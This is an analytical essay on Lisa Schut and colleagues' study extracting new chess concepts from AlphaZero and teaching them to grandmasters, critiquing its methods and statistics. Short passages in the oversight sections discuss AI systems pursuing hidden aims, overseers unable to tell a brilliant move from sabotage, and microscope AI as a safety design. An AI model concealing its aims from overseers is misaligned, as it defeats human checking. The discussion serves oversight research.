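# Lisa Schut's case for extracting knowledge from superhuman AI systems

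## The argument for learning what machines know

Lisa Schut is a machine-learning researcher and former competitive chess player who won the women's section of the Dutch championship in 2013. As an Oxford doctoral student working at Google DeepMind, Schut led a study of the company's chess program AlphaZero with Nenad Tomašev, Thomas McGrath, Demis Hassabis, Ulrich Paquet and Been Kim. The study is in interpretability, a field that tries to understand what a trained AI model represents and why it acts as it does. Most work in the field explains models in terms people already have. But Schut and the coauthors argue that where an AI system outperforms the best people, researchers should look inside it for knowledge that people lack, and then teach it to them.

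The argument exists in two versions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), presents it alongside an experiment on four chess grandmasters. A revised version by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the journal PNAS. They make different claims about people's place alongside AI, which bears on whether the argument concerns oversight, meaning people's ability to check, understand and correct what an AI system does.

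### AlphaZero, activations and Elo ratings

Chess programs have rivalled the best human players since Deep Blue met Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, but the early ones relied heavily on chess knowledge that expert programmers wrote into them. AlphaZero was trained without such knowledge or any human games. DeepMind started with a neural network with random parameters, let the system play against itself, and repeatedly adjusted the parameters using the resulting games.

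McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe AlphaZero's two parts, a network and a Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores possible continuations, applies the network to the positions it reaches, and uses the results to revise the move probabilities. Each sequence of moves and positions it explores is called a rollout.

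Each layer of the network between input and output computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The last layer of AlphaZero's main trunk produces 16,384 of them for every position. Researchers treat such a list as the coordinates of a point in a "latent space". They can record every number exactly, but the numbers are unlabeled, so interpretability researchers try to find out what they stand for.

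Elo ratings measure the strength of people and programs on one scale. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 75 points gives about 0.61. (In the preprint Schut and colleagues put it at 0.68, which does not fit the formula.)

### From superhuman play to teachable knowledge

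Schut and colleagues name three reasons a program may outplay people: its computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set computing power aside and call the other two, taken together, superhuman knowledge.

If AlphaZero won only because it examines more positions than a person can, people could learn nothing from it, because they can't match its computing capacity. Schut and her co-authors grant that this capacity does not transfer, but they argue that the ideas it produces may still be teachable. AlphaZero's training makes this somewhat plausible. Each round moves the network's first guess closer to the probabilities that the search produced, so the network can come to store a pattern that once took calculation to find. This does not show that the stored pattern is an idea a person could use.

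The authors' notation comes from Kim. H is what people know and M is what machines know. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, and M−H is what machines know and people do not. The sets are loosely defined. In the preprint, H and M are "representational spaces", a term the authors use interchangeably with knowledge. By 2025, H has become a vocabulary of concepts, together with the capabilities those concepts enable. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt that people and machines share exactly the same concepts even in the overlap. They give the example of sentiment, which a language model represents differently from a person.

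The standard example of M−H is a move in Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win the game and the match. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to an alignment workshop, said that people can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have based the move on a general concept that people do not yet understand.

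That is a supposition, though a reasonable one. AlphaGo also searched ahead, so we cannot tell from a single surprising move whether it came from an idea that applies elsewhere or from calculation specific to that board. To tell the two apart, someone has to isolate the idea and show that it works in new positions. Schut and colleagues therefore define a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and can be transferred to another agent. Their everyday example is a beak. A person who has learned what a beak is can use that knowledge to recognise birds they have never seen before.

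Schut and her coauthors argue that most interpretability research would miss a concept that only the machine has, because it tries to fit what the machine knows (M) into what humans also know (M∩H). A researcher picks a human idea and looks for it in the network, or marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They make the same criticism of analysts who went through AlphaZero's games by hand and picked out habits such as early pawn advances on the edges of the board, since those analysts could notice only patterns they already had concepts for.

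Kim told the workshop that the pixel-marking methods had fared badly. In 2018 Kim and collaborators replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones and found that the explanations hardly changed, although the predictions had become meaningless. They later proved that a family of these methods can do no better than guessing whether a prediction responds to a given feature, and tests on real data mostly confirmed this. Kim thought researchers had pretended M was H. But Kim also blamed the lack of a clear, measurable goal, which would have exposed the failure years earlier. This second explanation doesn't require machines to know anything humans don't, so the failure is evidence against the tools but little evidence of how large M−H is.

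Schut and colleagues next argue that people can learn some of M−H. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with guidance. The best human experts are closest to the machine's knowledge, so it is most likely to fall within their zone. Schut and colleagues therefore recommend a change of attitude. People usually treat AI systems as devices for solving problems, but they should demand that the systems teach the principles behind their decisions. A system that diagnoses cancer more accurately than any doctor is useful, but if doctors could also learn its rationale, they could combine it with their own ability to generalise.

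Someone who accepts all this might still expect the gap to close by itself, since larger models can do more and more of what people can do. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap narrowed while machines were approaching human performance and will widen once machines pass it. This reply is persuasive only to the extent that the machines' extra ability comes from concepts rather than computing power.

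### Where the idea came from

Kim had proposed most of this before the chess study, in a keynote at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim placed move 37 in the region that only machines represent and called for a language between people and AI that would expand what both represent. There would probably be many such languages, one for each kind of task. In the talk's abstract, published by ICLR as *Beyond interpretability*, Kim describes the ultimate goal as a language "that will enable us to learn from and be inspired by AI". Schut and colleagues don't use such a language in the chess study, but show their experts examples and leave them to find the pattern.

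A proposal to learn from AlphaZero also needed some evidence that people could understand its activations. McGrath and colleagues, among them Kim, Tomašev, Hassabis and Paquet, provided it in 2022. They sampled 100,000 recorded human games and, for the positions in them, computed AlphaZero's activations and the values of many familiar chess concepts. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. They repeated this for every layer and for successive stages of training.

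Many of the concepts could be predicted, although nobody had taught them to AlphaZero. For a good number, prediction accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome from piece counts alone, the weights settled near the values that chess teachers give the pieces. But AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. AlphaZero started with its first moves spread almost evenly and narrowed them down as it trained, while recorded human play started with an overwhelming preference for one opening move and became more varied over the centuries. Separate training runs also settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez opening, both of which many experts today consider equally good.

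Probes of this sort find correlations, so they can show that information is present in the activations but not that AlphaZero uses it. Still, two of the results suggested that AlphaZero's knowledge may extend beyond its overlap with human concepts. The probes' accuracy for the human concepts typically levelled off about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either selecting moves or computing features outside the list. When McGrath and colleagues decomposed the activations automatically, without starting from human concepts, most of the factors they found in the later layers remained unexplained. They ended by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

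### Why chess

Kim asked the workshop three awkward questions about teaching superhuman knowledge. If a system's knowledge exceeds everyone's, how can anyone tell that it is superhuman? Who should be the pupil in a field like medicine, where good doctors disagree? And how would a teacher verify that the pupil had learned something nobody knew before?

Chess has answers to all of these. Games end in wins, losses and draws, and Elo ratings put people and machines on the same scale, so it is clear which is stronger. Tournaments identify the best human players week by week. An experimenter can test learning by giving a player unseen positions and comparing their moves before and after instruction. Schut and colleagues add that centuries of recorded play give an unusually good estimate of H, which is needed to judge whether anything is new. It also helped that Schut knew the game as a player;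 Kim said the work would not have happened otherwise.

Success in chess is limited evidence that the methods would work in medicine or science, which, unlike chess, have no rating list or agreed final score. Schut and her coauthors say that their methods "could form a framework" for other systems, but that they do not explore this.

### From knowledge to oversight

Only one sentence in the preprint connects the project to the balance between people and machines. In it, Schut and colleagues write that the search for superhuman knowledge ultimately serves human-centred AI and "a world where human agency and capability do not come second". They dropped this sentence from the PNAS version, where they write about empowering human experts and make no explicit claim about oversight. The safety case comes from Kim, not from Schut or the paper.

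Kim made this argument in December 2023, starting from the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly between people. A listener from another culture cannot grasp it without first learning a good deal about Korea. Two people who wanted to agree on values that include *jeong* would first have to expand their vocabulary. Kim holds that people and AI systems face the same problem across a much wider gap, since they do not share even such basics as having families or wanting to survive. Some human values have no counterpart in the machine's vocabulary, and others may have one that people cannot read. If M and H coincided, alignment (making AI systems reliably act on human values) would be "easier, not easy", because only the technical problem would remain.

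Kim also argued that machine behaviour people are unprepared for is likely to come from M−H. Learning part of M−H would therefore help people state their values and anticipate harm. Kim even said that this might be the only way.

Move 37 shows why the claim has some force, though this is an inference that Kim does not draw. The move looked very strange to the commentators. Someone supervising AlphaGo without understanding the idea behind the move could not have told whether it was brilliant, a blunder or sabotage, and would have had to wait for the result. Waiting does no harm in Go, but when a system's decisions have serious and irreversible effects, an overseer needs to judge them beforehand, which requires understanding at least some of the concepts behind them.

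Kim's later work does not settle how the two aims fit together. Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding and control as two sides of one problem of communication. According to an attendee's account of a 2025 workshop talk, *is interpretability for control or for science*, Kim separates them. She calls moving knowledge from machines to humans interpretability, and bringing the machine's representations closer to human understanding "controllability", which is where she places alignment. On that division, teaching grandmasters is not in itself alignment work. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues again defend teaching as a way for people to keep up with AI, but concede that other methods may suit high-stakes safety work better.

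### An older relative: microscope AI

The idea of using a model's knowledge in place of the model predates the chess study. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, described it under the name microscope AI in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he warned was an interpretation of Olah's views. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. A later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), divides the proposal into two steps. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that it is not performing any optimisation of its own. They then use the same tools to work out what the model learned, and people act on that knowledge themselves.

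People ordinarily ask a translation program for translations, but with a microscope they would get access to the linguistic knowledge the program had absorbed. The safety benefit comes from developers never setting the system to act in the world.

Schut and colleagues share the second step, learning from the system, but not the first, which is to avoid running it as an agent. AlphaZero is trained to choose actions, and they don't ask anyone to hold such systems back. This makes their proposal easier to adopt, but it offers less protection. A microscope would make people safer even if they learned only harmless things from it, because no agent would be running. In Kim's version an agent may well be running, so any added safety has to come from what people learn.

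According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and saw more hope for interpretability in other uses, especially auditing, which means checking a model before deployment to see what it has learned. Olah also expected the concepts inside models to grow clearer up to about human level, then become "quite alien" while staying crisp. This amounts to a forecast of M−H, made four years before the preprint, and AlphaZero is a reasonable system to test it on. Hubinger was more hopeful about understanding models beyond human level, and thought an overseer with AI assistance might still understand models that an unaided person could not.

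### Aims and coverage

Learning what a system knows does not reveal its aim. If people learned everything AlphaZero has stored about chess, they would understand why its moves work, but they already knew that it aimed to win because DeepMind trained it to do so. Another program could use the same knowledge to prolong games or to lose convincingly. Because the aim in the chess study is fixed and known, the study cannot test whether extracted knowledge would expose a hidden aim. This objection is analytical, and neither the paper nor Kim's talk addresses it.

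The best answer to it begins with the kind of concept Schut and her colleagues look for, which is one that gives rise to plans. They note that plans have intermediate goals, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board, so learning such a concept means learning something about what the system is working towards over the next several moves. Kim's argument about vocabulary also applies here, because an overseer who has no concept of what a system is pursuing will not recognise the pursuit, even when the activations encode it plainly. On these answers, shared concepts are necessary for detecting some bad aims, but not sufficient. Detection would also take evidence about how a system uses its knowledge when its interests diverge from its overseers', which is closer to the auditing that Olah ranked first.

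The other difficulty is coverage. A member of Kim's audience pointed out that even if people learn some new concepts and H grows, what remains of M−H may still contain the concepts that matter most for safety. The questioner asked why we should expect H ever to grow enough, and why we shouldn't restrict M instead. Kim agreed that M and H will never coincide and that some of M may be beyond human intelligence. Kim said the community should therefore choose what to learn, and suggested starting from a particular problem such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. The recorded answer explains why people cannot learn all of M but does not address whether to restrict it.

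Choosing targets is a sound reply for faults that people have already noticed. It works less well for the unexpected behaviour that motivated Kim's argument, because nobody can select in advance the concept behind a surprise. The chess study's selection method makes this problem worse, though this is again an inference. Its filters discard nearly all candidate concepts and keep those that are novel and easy to pass on. That is sensible for teaching, but nothing suggests that dangerous knowledge is especially teachable. Kim can fairly reply that oversight can be useful without being complete. If a concept is real and an overseer has actually learned it, the overseer can judge one more class of the system's decisions on their merits.

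## Evidence from inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that nobody had named by starting from AlphaZero's choices. They assumed that when the tree search chooses one line of play over another, the reason appears in the network's activations as a direction in latent space. They computed many candidate directions, then discarded those that a weaker network could not learn from examples and those that human games represented as well as AlphaZero's games did.

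### From a search tree to a vector

For the preprint, Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a range of openings. To find ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, they compared the final version with an earlier one rated 75 Elo points lower and kept only the positions where the two networks preferred different moves, which left 3,974.

Schut and her colleagues ran the tree search on each position and took AlphaZero's preferred rollout, to a depth of five or ten moves. They paired it with inferior rollouts from the same tree, which AlphaZero had valued clearly lower or explored less often. Where two rollouts look equally good, the choice between them may be arbitrary, with no reason behind it to extract. Some inferior rollouts branch off at the first move and others further along the preferred line.

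Let z⁺ be the activations at some step of the preferred rollout and z⁻ those at the same step of an inferior one. A concept vector v assigns a weight to every activation in a layer, and v·z is the weighted sum. The method solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Schut and her coauthors require a concept to be minimal, so they minimise this norm, which drives most weights to exactly zero. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

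Suppose a network had only two activations, the differences z⁺ − z⁻ at two steps were (1, 0) and (2, −1), and the dot product of v with each difference had to be at least 1. Writing v as (a, b), the conditions are a ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1. Since a is at least 1, the norm of v is also at least 1, and only v = (1, 0) reaches that minimum. The second activation has zero weight in v, so the "concept" is just an increase in the first activation.

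The published equations do not include the "at least 1" in this example. They require only that the preferred rollout score no lower than the inferior one. The zero vector always satisfies that and has the smallest possible norm, so the equations as written give v = 0 for every one of these problems. Schut and colleagues evidently obtained other answers, so their program must have ruled zero out, perhaps with a margin like the one above. The preprint's appendix names a standard solver but gives no margin or normalisation, and outsiders cannot check the code because AlphaZero's codebase is proprietary. The gap is probably in the write-up rather than the work, but it prevents exact replication.

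Finding a vector is weak evidence of a concept. Layer 19, the last in AlphaZero's main trunk, has thousands of activations, while the search tree for one position supplies dozens of inequalities at most. With so many weights and so few conditions, a vector that satisfies them all will nearly always exist. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their candidates restate known ideas or apply to a single position. The important evidence is a vector's performance on positions that were not used to find it.

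### Trials on known concepts

Schut and colleagues validated the method on labelled human concepts. They fitted each vector on some of the examples and measured how often its inequalities held on the rest. At layer 19, the average fraction was 0.99 for the presence of a particular piece, 0.92 for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of chess puzzles grouped by strategic idea) and 0.76 for Stockfish's evaluation terms. For pieces, as few as ten examples were often almost enough.

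For pieces and Stockfish terms, a vector has to rank a position with the concept above one without it, so a random direction would succeed about half the time. The score of 0.76 is moderate by that standard, and individual scores range from 0.0 to 1.0. White's threats and Black's threats each scored 1.0 on Stockfish's blended measure, but the difference between them scored 0.4. A network that encodes two quantities linearly also encodes their difference linearly, so a low score may reflect a poor fit rather than a missing concept.

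The 0.92 on the Strategic Test Suite is weaker evidence than it seems. The vector had to separate preferred rollouts from inferior ones, which by design were rollouts AlphaZero had valued lower. It did not have to distinguish positions that show a theme from positions that don't. A vector that merely tracked AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome might therefore pass this test for every theme. The same doubt applies to the new concepts, since they come from the same kind of contrast.

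Schut and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect play, which probes alone cannot show. They replaced a position's activations z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where α sets how far to move towards the concept and β sets the size of the added piece relative to z. Amplifying a theme's vector in this way could make the network choose the listed solutions to that theme's puzzles more often. Vectors with higher held-out accuracy produced larger gains. The best setting of β was small, 0.01, and in tuning runs on the policy head the score fell from about 59 at that setting to 40 at the strongest push.

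This is causal evidence that such directions can influence AlphaZero's moves. But it concerns human themes, and a vector for generally good play would also help with puzzles. Amplifying one theme's vector on another theme's puzzles could rule out that explanation, but the preprint does not report this comparison.

### Teaching a weaker network

The teachability filter tests whether a vector represents something another agent can use. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's games for prototypes, positions whose preferred and inferior rollouts satisfy the vector's inequalities at every step. They chose as the student the latest saved version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This version could play chess but apparently lacked the concept. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes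 and tested it on others. They trained a control student the same way on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than the controls did on prototypes they had not seen, so memorisation cannot explain the gain. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

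The same students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Prototypes are therefore better training material in general, which explains some of the effect. An experiment in the preprint's appendix addresses this more directly. Schut and colleagues drew a graph linking concepts that tend to occur in the same positions, trained students on one concept, and tested them on linked and unlinked concepts. They subtracted the performance of a student trained on random positions from each result. The remaining gain was significantly larger for linked concepts, which would be surprising if every vector only measured who is winning.

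This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure in connection with the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because no suitable student existed and how many because the student did not learn. There is good evidence that the surviving concepts transfer between networks. Transfer to people is harder to establish, since the teacher and student have the same architecture and are two stages of one training run. Schut and colleagues concede that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching a human, and they tested the surviving concepts on grandmasters separately.

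### Measuring novelty

A concept that can be taught may not be new. Schut and colleagues considered judging novelty from verbal descriptions but saw several problems. Almost any complex chess idea is related to known ones, such as sacrificing material, but may still be new in how it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces. Any description will resemble existing concepts because its words already have meanings. Their method also does not produce descriptions, so they looked for a numerical measure of novelty instead.

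Schut and her colleagues first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to express them all.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 (policy head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
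| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23. The input ranks are almost equal, so Schut and colleagues conclude that the gap does not come simply from AlphaZero reaching more varied positions. That is reasonable but not decisive, because a nonlinear network can turn two sets of inputs of equal rank into activations of different rank. Schut and colleagues also report no sampling error for the comparison.

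The novelty score applies the same idea to single concepts. For each set of games, a singular value decomposition yields a list of perpendicular directions that span the activations. Schut and colleagues reconstructed each concept vector as closely as they could from the first *k* directions on the human list, did the same with AlphaZero's list, and subtracted AlphaZero's error from the human one. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's list gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. (As printed, the formula uses the factor of the decomposition with one entry per position, which does not match the length of v. Presumably they used the other factor.)

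This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Of 1,000 initial candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test and about 17 would pass both filters.

The rank comparison supports the conclusion that AlphaZero's games produce some patterns of activation in its network that a sample of human games does not. Schut and colleagues take it as evidence for a broader claim, that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge. But both sets of games pass through the same network, so the comparison reflects what grandmasters know only through the positions they reached. A grandmaster may understand a position that never arose in the sample. AlphaZero's network may also represent something in an ordinary position from a human game that the players missed, and the score would count that as human.

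The test may also be somewhat circular, since the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games and could fit those games better for that reason alone. This might help explain why nearly three-quarters of them passed. Extracting vectors from grandmaster games by the same method would show how large this advantage is, but the preprint describes no such control. The score can be used to discard concepts that human games plainly contain, but not to establish that the rest are new to people.

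### Evidence from other chess networks

Schut and colleagues acknowledge three restrictions on their search. They look only for linear concepts, which they call a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support. They also look only for sparse concepts, and they seek a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may involve several. Later researchers have studied related questions mostly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its recent networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, whereas AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so the later results apply to AlphaZero only by analogy.

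*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the contrast between preferred and inferior rollouts to an older, convolutional Leela network. Poupart decomposed the network's activations into features and trained one linear classifier to tell which kind of rollout a position came from. The classifier barely succeeded, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) between 0.54 and 0.58. This is evidence against a simple linear signature of good plans, though Poupart also reports difficulty in training good decompositions. It is weaker evidence against Schut's method, which fits a separate vector for each concept. The result also eases the worry that all the vectors track one general sense of who is winning, since such a direction should have made the rollouts easy to classify.

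There is better evidence for the assumption that plans leave traces in the activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela transformer without its search, on 22,500 hard puzzles that it solves. They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, and could cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They could also read the second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. However, their probe was bilinear, meaning it scored pairs of squares by multiplying their activations together. A method restricted to single directions could miss such a relation.

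The assumption of one concept per plan looks more doubtful. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, and found that the network considers alternative lines at the same time. Disturbing the squares important to one line often made it switch to the other. The components that mattered also varied with the type of puzzle. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down a whole Leela network into sparse features and traced their effects on each candidate move. In one position, the network gave checkmate in one a probability of only 28.8%, lower than that of another check, and each candidate had its own pathway of many features. Most of the features they list concern captures, checks and the movement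 of pieces, so a long strategic plan could still have a single theme. Even then, a sparse vector is a summary of the computation behind a plan, and probably a partial one.

Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23 because late layers tend to hold more complex concepts and are more likely to influence the move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, which studies a different network, a chess transformer. They could detect six human strategic concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but typically only 50–65% in a late one. They describe the late representations as alien. The decline shows where human concepts fade but not that new ones replace them, since the network may simply drop information it no longer needs.

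Late layers can also work against what earlier ones have computed. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela's network favours the winning move but the final output does not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A concept can therefore be present, correct and even causally active without determining the move. AlphaZero's search picks the preferred rollout, but the vector comes from the network, so a vector might describe something that the network alone would not act on. Amplifying the vector could show whether the network acts on it, but Schut and colleagues report this test only for concepts that people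 already had.

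## Evidence from four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts that passed their filters on four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion, Hou a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave a former world champion in blitz, a fast form of the game. Gukesh won the world title in December 2024, after the preprint appeared but before the PNAS version. These four were as likely as any human players to be close enough to AlphaZero's knowledge to learn from it. Kramnik already knew the program, having coauthored the 2022 study that found familiar chess concepts in its activations.

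### Puzzles in three phases

The experiment resembled ordinary chess training, in which a coach sets several puzzles on one theme and the student picks up the idea by solving them. In the first phase, each player chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. They worked at home and had one hour for the study phase and two hours for each solving phase, or about ten minutes per puzzle for a player with twelve.

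Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles randomly between the first and third phases, so neither set should have been systematically easier. They never labelled the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together, so the players had to find the pattern themselves.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player described the right reasoning for it. Checking the reasoning guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the scores depend partly on someone's judgement. In the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some puzzles had several viable moves, so a player could find a good alternative and still lose the point. Some of any improvement could therefore come from learning which of several similarly strong moves AlphaZero chooses, rather than from playing better.

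No two players studied the same concept. Schut and her coauthors did not know in advance which concepts people could learn, so they tried as many as possible. The evidence on each concept therefore comes from one person and at most eight puzzles.

### The scores

All four players matched AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions. The published results do not reveal which player had which score.

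| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. The first player gave five of the eleven additional correct answers.

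The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues take this to suggest that people could learn most of the concepts, but four puzzles per phase are too few to judge any single one. If a player learned nothing and had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle (the overall success rate in the experiment), luck alone would on average produce an apparent improvement on four or five of the 13 concepts and an apparent decline on just as many. The actual result is better than that, but nobody can tell which of the eight improvements are real.

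Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average agrees with the table, since the players gained 11 correct answers across 13 concepts. The standard error is harder to reconcile with the published counts. An ordinary standard error is the standard deviation of the gains divided by the square root of their number. The gains here are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. They vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed level and two lost one. The squares of these gains add up to 25, so the variance is

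(25 − 11²/13)/12 ≈ 1.31,

and the standard error is √(1.31/13), or about 0.32. Other combinations that fit the counts give the same figure or a larger one.

The main text does not explain the figure of 0.12, which may come from a different calculation. A gain of 0.85 is seven standard errors above zero if the standard error is 0.12, but at most 2.7 if it is calculated in the ordinary way. For 13 independent concepts, 2.7 standard errors corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which is significant by the usual convention. But 2.7 is the most favourable case, and concepts studied by the same player are not fully independent. Counting rises and falls gives weaker support. If the two were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time.

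### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One puzzle from the experiment begins at White's ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3 (written 9.Be3), a natural choice that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead. Black can attack it there by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

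White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later only if Black's pawn is on h6. In AlphaZero's line, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for two pieces worth six together. But Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, and White can go on bringing out pieces and stands better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

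A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, a quiet move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king. The sacrifice goes against the usual advice on king safety, but it opens the position at a bad moment for Black.

Strong players know the elements of both plans, such as provoking a weakness or giving up material for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero combines them in a new way. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. They concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Their graph of related concepts links this one to recapturing pieces and to gaining space for White, which narrows the description only a little.

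The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues see this as a sign that people can learn the concept, though they say they are speculating. The preprint also discusses a concept that the grandmaster who studied it did not learn. Only one person tried each concept, so it is impossible to tell whether such a failure came from the concept, the choice of puzzles or the player. Schut and colleagues say overthinking may have affected the scores.

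The players commented favourably, calling ideas "clever" and "something new", and one said a solution was hard to spot even after seeing it. Schut and colleagues suspect that people miss such plans because experience has taught them which ideas belong in which positions. In a puzzle for another concept, White's queen and rooks are massed near Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep an advantage. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

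### Other explanations for the gain

By the end of the second phase, each player had repeatedly seen AlphaZero reject natural moves in the puzzles. They may have started the third phase looking for stranger moves in general, which could raise their scores on every concept even if they had learned none of them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, known as priming, in the PNAS version, but argue that top players are probably harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

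That is reasonable, but the four players missed 39 of 52 puzzles in the first phase, so their usual alertness left plenty of room for improvement. The paper's account of how AlphaZero differs from people also makes priming more plausible. If people miss AlphaZero's plans because of habit, a general lesson to distrust habit would help them find many such plans. That lesson would be useful to learn from a machine, but it would not be the specific concept that a vector represents.

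A control group could have separated learning a concept from improving generally by studying AlphaZero's solutions. Some players would have studied puzzles from the concept on which they were later tested, and others AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The experiment on networks had a control of this kind. Such a control matters because student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions.

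Schut and colleagues could hardly have recruited a second group of world champions, who have little time to spare. But each of the four players could have served as their own control by studying AlphaZero's solutions for half of their concepts and then solving new puzzles for all of them. A larger gain on the studied concepts would have been evidence that the players had learned those concepts specifically, though with so few puzzles, only a large difference would have been detectable.

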